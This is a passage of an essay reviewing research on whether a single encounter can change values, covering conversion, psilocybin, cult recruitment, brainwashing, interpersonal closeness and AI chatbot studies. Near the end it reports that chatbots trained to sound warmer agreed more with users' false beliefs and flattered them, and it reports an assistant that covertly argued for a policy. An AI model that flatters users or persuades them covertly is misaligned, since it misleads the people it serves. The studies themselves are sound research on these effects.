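If months of doubt usually come first, people are crediting the encounter with a change that it only completed. If Marta had been uneasy about her opposition to the hostel for a year, an hour with a refugee might change her for good, but the same hour would do very little for a neighbour who had no such doubts. Some people may also be more susceptible by temperament. The psychologist George Coe studied 77 people who had converted or tried to, and found that those with striking conversions were more open to hypnosis and more prone to odd impulses and vivid half-waking images than those who had gone to revivals hoping for such an experience and felt nothing unusual.

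### A single dose of psilocybin

Trials of psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", avoid the worst problem with conversion stories. The researchers decide who receives the drug and when, and they follow up everyone who took it, including the people on whom it had no effect.

The best-known trial, by Roland Griffiths and colleagues, gave 36 healthy volunteers psilocybin on one day and methylphenidate, a stimulant, on another. According to the summary in *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin*, both the volunteers and other people who rated them reported better attitudes and behaviour two months later. The volunteers still reported such changes at 14 months, but by then everyone had taken psilocybin, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

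Later trials with a separate placebo group also found that people consider the psilocybin experience very meaningful. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, people took psilocybin or a placebo at a meditation retreat. Four months later, 35 per cent of the psilocybin group ranked the experience among the five most meaningful of their lives, and another 50 per cent ranked it among the top ten. Most of the placebo group said theirs was about as meaningful as something that happens once a month, once a year or once every five years.

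A meaningful experience does not necessarily change a person's character, and the early evidence that it did has held up badly. Among Griffiths's volunteers, those who had the strongest mystical experiences seemed to become lastingly more open, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) then compared psilocybin with a common antidepressant in people with depression. Six weeks later, according to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, openness had risen by 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with the antidepressant, so whatever made these patients more open was not specific to the psychedelic experience.

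Two studies from 2026 found no clear evidence that psychedelics increase openness. *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany* (Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 Berlin students who first tried a psychedelic during the year with 1,066 who never had. The new users gained 0.19 SD in openness, but the confidence interval just reached zero and the study was not randomised. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 89 healthy people to 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. It found no difference between the groups in openness or any other personality trait after 8 or 85 days.

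The same trial provides the most direct evidence on values. Participants rated how much they had changed since the experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The table shows the differences from the placebo group. Brackets mark differences that chance could easily explain.

| | 10 mg, day 8 | 10 mg, day 85 | 25 mg, day 8 | 25 mg, day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
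| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.20 | −0.25 | (−0.15) | (−0.10) |
| Appreciation of life | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Concern for others rose by about half a step on the scale and had not faded after twelve weeks, whereas the effects of most messages shrink by half within days. At the lower dose, concern with achievement fell at the same time, as Schwartz's circle of values would predict.

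Nobody measured these values before the dose, so the participants had to compare themselves with a remembered earlier self, as Miller's interviewees had, though over weeks instead of years. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues did measure personality before the dose, and they found no change in it. The change in values could still be real, since values can change while traits stay the same, as they seem to in religious converts. But a trial that gave people one of Schwartz's questionnaires before the dose and again a year later would be far more convincing.

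Beliefs about the nature of reality may change more readily than values. In *Learning from boundlessness*, a 2026 analysis of reports from about 90 psychedelic users, 82 per cent described a changed understanding of reality. The most common change, at 29 per cent, was a stronger sense that nature is alive and communicates. Only 11 per cent mentioned a shift in their purpose and values. Some changes went in opposite directions, with 9 per cent becoming more religious and 6 per cent more agnostic. These figures again rely on people's own accounts of how they changed.

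### Blinding and expectation

Participants in a good drug trial don't know whether they have had the drug. The placebo in Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues' trial was starch, and few people can have mistaken it for psilocybin for long. Someone who has hallucinated all afternoon and is then asked how life has changed has good reason to report a change, while someone who took starch will say that nothing changed. The 10 mg dose did as well as the 25 mg dose, which is a little suspicious, although the smaller dose may be enough.

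Griffiths's volunteers had even more reason to expect a change. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* notes that all of them took part in religious or spiritual activities, 56 per cent daily. Before the session they spent eight hours with the researchers, who told them that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight. *Secular Mysticism* (2026) traces the questionnaires to a 1962 experiment in which divinity students took psilocybin or a placebo in a chapel during a service. The resulting measure used categories similar to William James's, so modern volunteers partly describe their session in terms he drew from converts.

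*Catalyst for change* reports that in the trial comparing psilocybin with the antidepressant, patients' expectations did not noticeably affect how much their personality changed on psilocybin, so expectation can't easily explain everything. But the setting seems to matter. In *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, a survey of people who took the drug on their own, only 22 per cent had what the researchers counted as a complete mystical experience. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* (2026) reports that the link between such experiences and later benefits is much weaker outside clinical trials.

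### Can a speaker bring it about?

Despite these doubts, it seems that adults can change deeply in a day. Ratisbonne did, some of Miller's 55 very probably did, and the psilocybin trials found differences from placebo that lasted for months.

It is much less clear that another person can cause such a change by talking. Psilocybin acts on the brain directly, and a speaker has nothing comparable. Ratisbonne's friend argued with him several times and got him to wear a medal. Revival preachers had music, prayer, a crowd and listeners who badly wanted to be converted, and some of those listeners still went home disappointed. (Groups that demand total commitment rely on much longer contact, which makes them a different case.)

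A success rate of about one in a hundred, as in Seattle, would also be very hard to see in the experiments on conversation. In the Miami canvass, about 250 people talked about transgender rights, so that rate would mean the conversation transformed two or three of them. If each had become 50 points warmer on the feeling thermometer, the group's average would have risen by half a point, far too little for a trial of that size to detect.

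## Cult recruitment and coercive persuasion

In the mid-1970s, many parents in Europe and North America believed that new religious groups could turn an ordinary student into a devoted follower within days, even against the student's will. The best-known group was the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its young Western members, whom the public called Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners Moon chose for them. Two researchers followed the guests at its workshops, including those who went home and never came back, so the evidence goes beyond converts' stories.

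### From the street to membership

Recruitment usually began with a conversation in the street. A young Finn living abroad told The Spectator (1981) about meeting another Finn, who said she could recognise a fellow Finn by the nose and took out a leaflet. The same article describes a Canadian who had been in England for only two days when members befriended her and took her to a weekend at the Church's farm. After the street conversation, recruits often went first to dinner at a local centre, where they heard a short talk and were invited to a two-day workshop.

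At the workshop, guests heard lectures on Moon's theology and discussed them in small groups with members. The members also practised "love-bombing", organised displays of affection that made each guest feel welcome and admired. Sexton (1984) writes in *Tuna-fishing Messiah* that they did not leave a guest alone for a moment. The sociologist Eileen Barker, who discusses love-bombing in *The making of a Moonie* (1984), attended several workshops. In Liverpool someone told her that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Barker (2018) writes in *The Unification Church* that members at a camp in California asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast and then explained what the dreams meant.

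Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, describes going to a workshop under cover to see whether the Church also weakened its guests with hunger and lack of sleep, as many people assumed. Galanti slept until 8:30 or 9, ate three meals and about two snacks a day, and learned at once which church was running the event. Other centres were less open, and Sexton reports that 18 per cent of American members realised which church they were joining only after they had joined.

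Guests who wanted to continue went on to longer workshops, which totalled 21 days in one American study. In Dawson's *Cults and New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Roy Wallis explains that such groups filled nearly all of the day for those who then joined. Members normally lived with the group and worked for it, and many broke with their family, friends and career.

Only the talk in the street and the dinner were single encounters like those canvassers have. The workshop lasted a whole weekend, and the people who joined had weeks of further contact before they did.

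### How many guests joined

Barker obtained a list of the Church's British members, interviewed a random sample of them for eight hours or more each and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90 per cent of them did not join, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. Sexton's review of the book gives more detail: 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. (Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* has fewer than 25 per cent joining for more than a week and 5 per cent remaining after one year, but Barker's own articles support the 10 per cent.)

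The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests in the United States at about the same time. His *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) reports that 71 per cent left after the first two days and 9 per cent eventually joined. The table shows the percentages from both studies as numbers of people.

| | London area, per 1,000 guests | United States, 104 guests |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the two-day workshop | 1,000 | 104 |
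| Stayed for longer workshops | not known | 30 |
| Joined | 100 | 9 |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | not known |

The two studies found that nearly the same share of guests joined, but Galanter's included only 104 guests, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 16 per cent.

Neither study counted the people members stopped in the street. If one in a hundred of them later came to a workshop, the 1,000 London guests would have come from 100,000 conversations, and the 40 lasting members would be one in 2,500 of the people stopped. The real number could be several times higher or lower, but most people who spoke to a member certainly never went to a workshop.

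The high turnover also explains why the Church stayed so small. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners called in. One of them, the chair of an anti-cult group, knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, because many more people joined than stayed.

### Convinced guests who went home

After the first weekend, the guests who stayed on felt closer to the group and accepted more of its teaching than those who left. But among those who stayed on, the ones who eventually joined felt no closer to the group and accepted no more of its teaching than the ones who later dropped out. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside the group.

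Suppose two guests, Anna and Ben, find the lectures equally convincing. Anna has a job to go back to and a sister who expects a call on Sunday. Ben has just moved to the city, and nobody will notice if he doesn't come back. Galanter's results suggest that Ben is more likely to join. If so, the workshop may change both guests' beliefs equally but transform only Ben's life.

This comparison had only about 9 joiners and 21 late leavers. Chance could produce a gap of up to 0.8 SD between groups that small, so the joiners may have believed considerably more than the late leavers without Galanter being able to detect it. The difference in outside ties must have been large to show up. There is also some doubt about how freely the guests answered. Langone's *Research on Destructive Cults* notes that Galanter got almost full cooperation in most of his studies of the Church, whereas another team posted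 100 questionnaires to cult members and received no replies.

### Is 4 per cent a little or a lot?

Barker concluded that the Church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". This mattered because some parents were paying "deprogrammers" thousands of pounds or dollars to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their faith. The deprogrammers justified this by saying the children could not leave on their own, but Barker found that most members did. She adds that many of the kidnapped members went back to the Church more fanatical than before.

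Critics of cults, including the psychologist Michael Langone, draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They find it remarkable that about 4 per cent of guests gave up their ordinary lives after a weekend. By their count, only about 1 per cent of the people at a Billy Graham rally come forward, and those people go home to their families and jobs.

Both sides can be right, since a method can fail with 96 people out of 100 and still completely change the lives of the other four. Barker's figures refute the claim that nobody can resist the workshops, but they don't show that the workshops were weak. To judge how strong they were, we need to know whom to compare the 4 per cent with.

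The comparison with the rallies is unfair to Graham. A rally audience includes many people who came along with a friend, while the workshop guests had already stopped for a stranger and agreed to give up a weekend. The lasting recruits might be only one in 2,500 of all the people whom members stopped in the street, far below the critics' figure for the rallies. It might be fairer to compare the guests with the people who came forward in Seattle, 6 to 16 per cent of whom later credited the rally with making them church members. The workshops' 4 per cent no longer looks remarkable next to that, except that joining the Unification Church demanded much more than joining an ordinary congregation.

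The guests who joined may also have been ready for a change. Barker asked people what their ideals in life had been when they met the Church. According to Sexton, the answer that best distinguished members from other people was "something", but they did not know what. Someone that unsure of their ideals might have joined another demanding group the following month.

Neither study had a control group that could settle this. Barker gave questionnaires to people outside the Church, but nobody chose at random who could attend a workshop. If the Church had turned away half of the applicants by lot, hardly any of them would have been full-time Unificationists two years later, so the workshops and what came after them probably caused most of the 4 per cent to be members. But we can't tell how many of the people turned away would have devoted themselves to another cause, or whether their values would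 have differed from those of the people who got in.

By the time Barker counted the 4 per cent, they had attended longer workshops and lived among members for up to two years, so the weekend alone did not produce that result either. The weekend itself only led some guests to stay for the next workshop, which is a much smaller change.

### Prisoners of war in Korea

The Church could surround its guests with members for a weekend but could not easily keep them there. During the Korean War (1950–1953), Chinese forces held thousands of American soldiers for months or years and tried to win them over to communism. If controlling someone's surroundings is enough to change their values, it should have worked in these camps.

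*Brainwashing*, a 1960 review by Schein, a psychologist who had studied returning prisoners, describes how the Chinese ran their prisoner-of-war camps. They separated officers from their men, banned religious services and used informers so that prisoners could not trust one another. They delivered only letters that were harmless or contained bad news. Every day the prisoners had to attend a political lecture and then discuss it. Those who cooperated got fresh fruit, cigarettes and more freedom to move around, while those who resisted lost food or medicine and could face hard labour.

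Many prisoners complied by signing peace petitions, making radio broadcasts or asking others to cooperate. Estimates of the share who collaborated at least once range from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on what counts as collaboration. But Schein says there was "virtually none" of the ideological conversion the Chinese had wanted. The website Korean War Educator lists 7,140 captured Americans, of whom 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home. Those 21 were about one in 210 of the survivors. Some of them may have stayed for reasons other than conversion, such as fear of punishment for what they had done in the camp.

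In Schein's account, most of the prisoners withdrew from one another and cooperated as much as they needed to survive, so their behaviour is poor evidence about their values. A hungry prisoner who signs a petition knows who is watching and what he can gain by signing, unlike the students whose meal-card purchases researchers recorded without their knowledge.

The camps may also have failed because the teaching was bad. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. Better-trained staff had more success in a prison in Peking (now Beijing), where the Chinese held Western missionaries, professionals and businesspeople. Perhaps no more than 50 Western prisoners went through the full treatment, which Schein divides into two phases:

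- In "unfreezing", guards and cellmates broke down the prisoner's confidence in himself. He slept and ate badly, could not write home and sometimes wore chains. His Chinese cellmates, who were further along in their own reform, pressed him day and night for weeks or months to admit his crimes.
- In "changing", the prisoner came to see his cellmates as people who sincerely wanted to help him. He began to judge his past by their standards, and once he confessed in those terms they gave him the company and approval he had been missing.

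The cellmates' most effective arguments drew on values the prisoner already held. If a missionary believed in humility, they pointed out that his mission employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys. Rokeach's sessions worked similarly, but they took less than an hour and the students could go home afterwards. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied the same kind of prisoners, stressed that the Chinese Communists saw the process as morally uplifting and even therapeutic. His remark, which Kent and Lindquist quote in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, helps explain why the cellmates could seem so sincere.

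Even in Peking, few prisoners still defended communism after their release. Of the Americans who did so when they reached Hong Kong, several later wondered how they could have believed it, and several others kept wavering. But several went on living by the ethical principles they had learned in prison, despite hostility at home. Schein gives no exact numbers, but these cases show that months of coercion can sometimes change an adult's values for years. He thought such a change required both a predisposed prisoner and a skilfully run cell. Whether it lasted depended on how well it fitted the prisoner's other values and on whether people at home supported it.

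### The cost of leaving

If persuasion depends so much on the company people keep, a group may gain more by making it hard to leave than by making a strong first impression. The sociologist Stephen Kent has argued that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for obtaining them. Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist, proposed studying it through exit costs, meaning everything a member would lose or suffer by leaving. On a simple version of this view, a member leaves only if

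value of life outside − exit cost > value of life inside

Suppose Ben has been a member for three years. He would rate his life in the Church at 40 out of 100 and an ordinary life at 60, so he would leave if leaving had no drawbacks. But he has given away his savings and has not spoken to his parents since he joined. His wife is a member, and he has learned to think of the outside world as satanic. If these drawbacks lower the value of life outside by 30 points, it is worth only 30 to him, and he stays.

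Ben ranks the life he had before above his current one, even though he works long hours for the Church and tells strangers that he is happy. Some of the 4 per cent who were still members after two years may, like him, only appear to have changed their values, so the share whose values had changed for good may be lower than 4 per cent. It could also be higher, since some of those who left may have kept part of what they had come to care about.

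People who try to leave a cult can face extreme consequences. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by poison. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that several of the dead had been shot while trying to escape and that nearly 300 were under 17. We therefore cannot infer from the death toll how many people were willing to die for Jones, although people often cite the deaths as proof of mind control.

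Most members of the Unification Church evidently did not stay long, despite what they stood to lose by leaving. Those who left within two years had had less time than Ben to build up anything to lose, but the members' children had spent their whole lives in the Church, and Barker found that a large majority of the oldest group of these children had also left. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long exposure to a group's teaching permanently fixes a person's values.

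### The dispute over brainwashing

Scholars disagree partly about what "brainwashing" means. Kent and Lindquist point out that some writers use the word for a programme, such as isolation, forced confession and intense study of doctrine, while others use it for the state of mind the programme is supposed to produce. A group can run such a programme even if it fails with most people. Barker's counts are evidence about how often the Church's methods worked, so they don't refute the claim that such a programme exists.

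Psychologists and psychiatrists have tended to support the brainwashing theory and sociologists to reject it, with exceptions on both sides. Barker complained in a 1986 review that supporters seldom studied current members and relied heavily on people who had been through deprogramming. Those people describe their time in a group much more harshly than members who left on their own do, and they had usually just spent days with someone telling them they had been brainwashed. The sociologist Richardson adds that supporters sometimes misrepresented the earlier research on prisoners in Korea and China. Introvigne writes in *Brainwashing* that the American courts and most scholars of religion have rejected the theory.

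Experts on both sides testified in court, and some were paid well for it. The Unification Church sponsored academic conferences, and Barker, who first came across the Church through one of them, defended scholars who attended. These ties don't make her counts wrong, and Galanter's separate study found nearly the same share of joiners. But the money and loyalty involved are a reason to trust the counts more than either side's general conclusions.

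The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Zablocki, who defended the term "brainwashing", denied that it has anything to do with the loss of free will. Barker, who had spent years arguing against the term, later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former member of a political cult, describes brainwashing as a slow process with many layers, and says that groups typically don't use it when they first meet a recruit.

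## Closeness and attachment formed in one meeting

Psychologists can create closeness between two strangers in 45 minutes, though it is gentler than what the Unification Church created with a weekend of love-bombing. If people tend to adopt the standards of those they feel close to, closeness formed in a single meeting might change their values even when an argument would not.

### Thirty-six questions

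*The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (Aron, Melinat and colleagues, 1997) describes what later researchers call the fast-friends procedure. Students in a psychology class each sat down with someone they didn't know. Each pair got 36 slips of paper in three sets and spent 15 minutes on each set. One student read a slip aloud, both answered it, and then the other read the next one.

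Suppose Marta and the man on the train did this. In the first set of questions, they would say whom they would most like to have dinner with and whether they would like to be famous. In the second, they would describe their best and worst memories. By the third, Marta would be telling him what she liked about him, when she last cried in front of someone and which family member's death would disturb her most.

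Other pairs made small talk about haircuts, favourite holidays and artificial Christmas trees. Afterwards, all the students rated how close they felt to their partner on two seven-point scales. On one, they chose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, and on the other, they compared this relationship with their other relationships. Among 50 pairs, the average closeness rating was 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. That is very large for a psychology experiment, although with so few pairs the true difference could be much smaller.

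The closeness students reported could reflect demand effects, since the instructions told them that their task was to get close. In a further experiment with 69 pairs, Aron and colleagues left closeness out of the instructions for half the pairs, and those pairs felt just as close as the others. But a student who has to tell a stranger what she likes about him can probably still guess the experiment's purpose.

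The researchers compared these students with 296 others at the same university who had used the circles to rate the closest relationship in their lives. Ratings of new partners averaged 3.82, and ratings of closest relationships averaged 4.65 (SD 1.50). After 45 minutes, the average student felt closer to a stranger than about 30 per cent of the comparison group felt to the person closest to them, judging by their ratings. Aron and colleagues warn that people may use the scale differently in an experiment, for example by picking the fourth pair of circles to mean "close, for a person I met an hour ago".

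The researchers did little follow-up. About seven weeks later, they had answers about 58 pairs. Of these, 57 per cent had talked again, 35 per cent had done something together and 37 per cent had sat together in class. In an earlier class, the figures for 53 pairs were 70, 49 and 62 per cent. Neither class had a control group for this comparison, and students who attend the same lectures often talk anyway. The figures also measure only contact, so they don't show how much of the closeness remained.

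### Why closeness is not yet attachment

Aron and colleagues meant only to create a temporary feeling of closeness, and they doubted that it brought loyalty, dependence or commitment. Those belong more to what developmental psychologists call attachment, the kind of bond a small child has with a parent. *Adult Romantic Attachment* (Fraley and Shaver, 2000) lists three marks of attachment: people try to stay near the other person and are distressed by separation, they turn to that person when ill or frightened, and they feel secure enough in the bond to explore and take risks.

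Marta could feel very close to the man on the train without being attached to him. She would be attached to him if she missed him for weeks, rang him when she had bad news and felt braver about changing jobs because he was there.

In the research that Fraley and Shaver review, romantic attachments took about two years to form on average. That estimate may be too long. In *Attachment Features and Functions in Adult Romantic Relationships*, Vicary, Heffernan and colleagues (2012) found that people in longer relationships relied on their partners more as attachment figures, but that this reliance changed relatively little when people were followed over time. Selective dropout could explain both results. Couples who never form a bond tend to separate, so those still together after two years would be more attached even if each had bonded within months.

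Eastwick and Finkel (2008) go further, suggesting that anxiety about a particular partner may be a sign that the attachment system is active from the start of a romance. After one evening with someone, Marta might start worrying about whether that person likes her. Such worry is still far from relying on the person for comfort and security, and none of this research shows that an adult can form that kind of bond in one meeting.

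### One session with a chatbot

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave 492 university students a 15-minute text version of the procedure. Each student answered either eight personal questions or eight small-talk questions, and read a partner's answer after each one. The students believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students, and others from PaLM 2, an older Google language model that had invented six student characters.

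The table shows how close participants felt afterwards when they thought their partner was human, on a scale with nine pairs of circles.

| | Answers by humans | Answers by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |

With personal questions, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the humans' did, by about 0.36 SD. The difference with small talk could be due to chance. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, because its characters wrote more about themselves, their feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who did so. The AI made these details up, while the human students had to tell a stranger about their real lives and may have been more guarded.

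Closeness averaged 3.72 among people who were told their partner was an AI, compared with 4.17 among those who thought it was human. Most of this difference, about 0.24 SD, was probably there before the main questions began. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during the conversation with a supposed AI and by 1.21 with a supposed human, which accounts for only 0.18 of the 0.45 points. So people seem to start out more distant from an AI but warm to it almost as much as to a human.

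Overall, personal questions did not produce more closeness than small talk, which conflicts with Aron and colleagues' main result. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* notes that few later studies have compared the procedure with other activities. The conflict may be explained by the shorter session, and also by the use of answers written in advance, which could not respond to what a participant had said.

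*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* sets out a theory that people feel close when they reveal something about themselves and the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. Two Italian experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues, with 163 and 158 people, support this theory. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* that people felt closer to a chatbot that replied warmly than to one that kept to the facts. Personal questions helped only indirectly, by giving the chatbot more to respond to warmly.

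Similarity may also help people feel close. In the experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), anxious people felt more connected to a chatbot that wrote as if it were anxious, even though they knew it was an AI.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

These experiments measured closeness within minutes, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a further survey after a month without the chatbot.

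The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model, by altering its internal activity. The friendlier versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, talked about themselves and showed interest in a relationship with the user. The more reserved versions avoided all this. Participants did not know which version they would get, and the researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

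In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked with the friendly versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. Over the month, people felt less and less understood, and sadness rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

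Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants showed a pattern they describe as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. Some people will show this pattern by chance because weekly ratings go up and down, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a reserved one. The difference was about one more for every 11 when friendly versions that discussed personal matters were compared with reserved versions that discussed politics.

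At the end of a month with the chatbot, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44 per cent did. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28 per cent did so after one session. People weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

Some questions appeared in both trials. The table shows differences in points out of 100, with brackets around those that could be due to chance.

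| | One session, measured about a month later | Four weeks, measured at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship: friendly minus reserved | (1.3) | 5.8 |
| Wish for AI companionship: personal minus political topics | (2.7) | 7.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious: friendly minus reserved | (0.9) | 4.9 |

One session seems to have had little lasting effect, while a month of sessions had modest effects. But the comparison favours the longer trial, because its participants answered just after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after theirs. The longer trial's effects might also have shrunk if the researchers had waited another month.

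Sadness at parting and a wish to discuss problems with the chatbot resemble the first two marks of attachment. They are much weaker than what a child or a spouse feels, and nobody observed how long the sadness lasted after access ended. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* cites research suggesting that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular use to form. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that people with a friendly version saw it as more like a friend by the first weekly survey, and that this view then changed little.

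### Does closeness change values?

Very few studies have measured both closeness and change in values. The nearest may be Santoro and Broockman's study, in which people talked by video with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day, which is also the topic of the fourth of Aron's 36 questions for creating closeness. The calls made people feel warmer towards the other party's voters but produced no convincing change in their answers about democratic standards. However, warmth towards a party's voters isn't the same as closeness to one person, who might have more influence.

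Aron and colleagues found one change in general outlook. Among 97 pairs who had answered the personal questions, people described themselves as more trusting of others and more comfortable depending on them than they had before. But the researchers measured this within minutes, compared people only with their own earlier answers, and suspected that the change was temporary. The change is also closer to a belief about other people than to a value.

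People can become close without agreeing. In another of their experiments, with 71 pairs, those who disagreed about something that mattered to them felt as close as those who did not. They may never have discovered the disagreement, since none of the questions was about politics or religion, and the researchers did not test whether their views had moved closer together. If Marta and the refugee spent their hour talking about childhood memories, she might become very fond of him and never think about the hostel.

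Friendliness might make a deliberate attempt at persuasion more effective. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) describes a text experiment in which one AI agent tried to persuade a person while a second agent took part in the conversation. People changed their attitudes most when the second agent accepted the argument and everyone had first had an icebreaker session. The experiment measured attitudes rather than values, and the second agent's example accounted for part of the change.

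A chatbot that is good at making people feel close may also challenge them less. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that chatbots trained to sound warmer were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Kirk and colleagues' model also flattered people and agreed with them more as it was made friendlier. Such a chatbot would tend to confirm the values people already have. This is a tendency of current training methods, though, and a developer could try to build a chatbot that is both warm and persistent in argument.

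### From one meeting to many

One meeting might still change values indirectly, by leading to more meetings. Suppose Marta likes the refugee so much that she asks for his number. They meet every week, she comes to depend on his friendship, and after two years she cares more about strangers. The hour on the train would have started the change, but the hundred later meetings would have caused most of it. With a chatbot, the second meeting is easier because she only has to pick up her phone.

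This route has four links:

1. The first meeting creates closeness.
2. Closeness makes the person come back.
3. Repeated meetings create attachment.
4. Attachment, or simply more conversation, changes the person's values.

Experiments support the idea that one conversation can create closeness, whether with a person or a chatbot. It is much less certain that this closeness brings people back. Aron's students often met again, but they shared a class. Kirk and colleagues found that one friendly session had no clear effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later, although they could have missed a small effect. Before their longer trial, 33 per cent of participants said they had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Many people therefore do go back, but we can't tell whether a good first conversation or existing loneliness is the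 reason.

The four-week trial supports the third link but did not test the second, because the researchers paid people to return. In ordinary life, people who found the chatbot dull would have stopped after a day or two, and those who liked it might have talked for hours. The average effect of a fixed ten minutes a day could therefore overstate the effect on the first group and understate it on the second.

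There is hardly any direct evidence for the fourth link. A month with a friendly chatbot slightly increased people's belief that AI is conscious, but that is a belief about AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views (2026)*, an assistant that covertly argued for a policy shifted hypothetical votes by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Its users seldom raised subjects that let it argue for the policy, so this is weak evidence about a companion that someone talks to about how to live.

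Even if every link holds, the effect of the first meeting could be very small on average. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a first conversation with a chatbot, and 50 of them return because of it. If 10 of those become attached and 2 of the 10 change their values, the first conversation has indirectly changed the values of 2 people in 1,000. An effect that rare would not show up in the averages of a trial like Kirk and colleagues'.

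## Single AI conversations about opinions and factual beliefs

An AI can change people's minds without making them feel close to it. In the experiments that test this most directly, researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade a person about one belief or policy in a typed conversation of about ten minutes. These experiments measured beliefs and attitudes rather than values, but several of the research teams questioned people again weeks or months later, so we can see how much of the effect lasts.

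### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the first strong result. Its 2,190 American participants each believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the CIA had President Kennedy killed. They described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence. An AI summarized the theory in a sentence, and they rated how sure they were that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had their evidence and tried to refute it. This took about eight minutes, and afterward they rated the sentence again. People in the control group talked with the AI about something neutral. Everyone knew it was an AI.

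Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Treated participants lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of them ended up below 50, the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers kept only people who started above 50, which could have lowered later scores through regression to the mean, but belief in the control groups fell by only 1 and 3 per cent.

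The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so probably no more than a seventh of the effect had faded. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points would remain. None of the advertisements or opinion pieces described earlier kept as much of their effect for as long.

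Other trials used the method on different theories or with a newer model. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, tested it on theories about Covid-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it on new theories within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the original test with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

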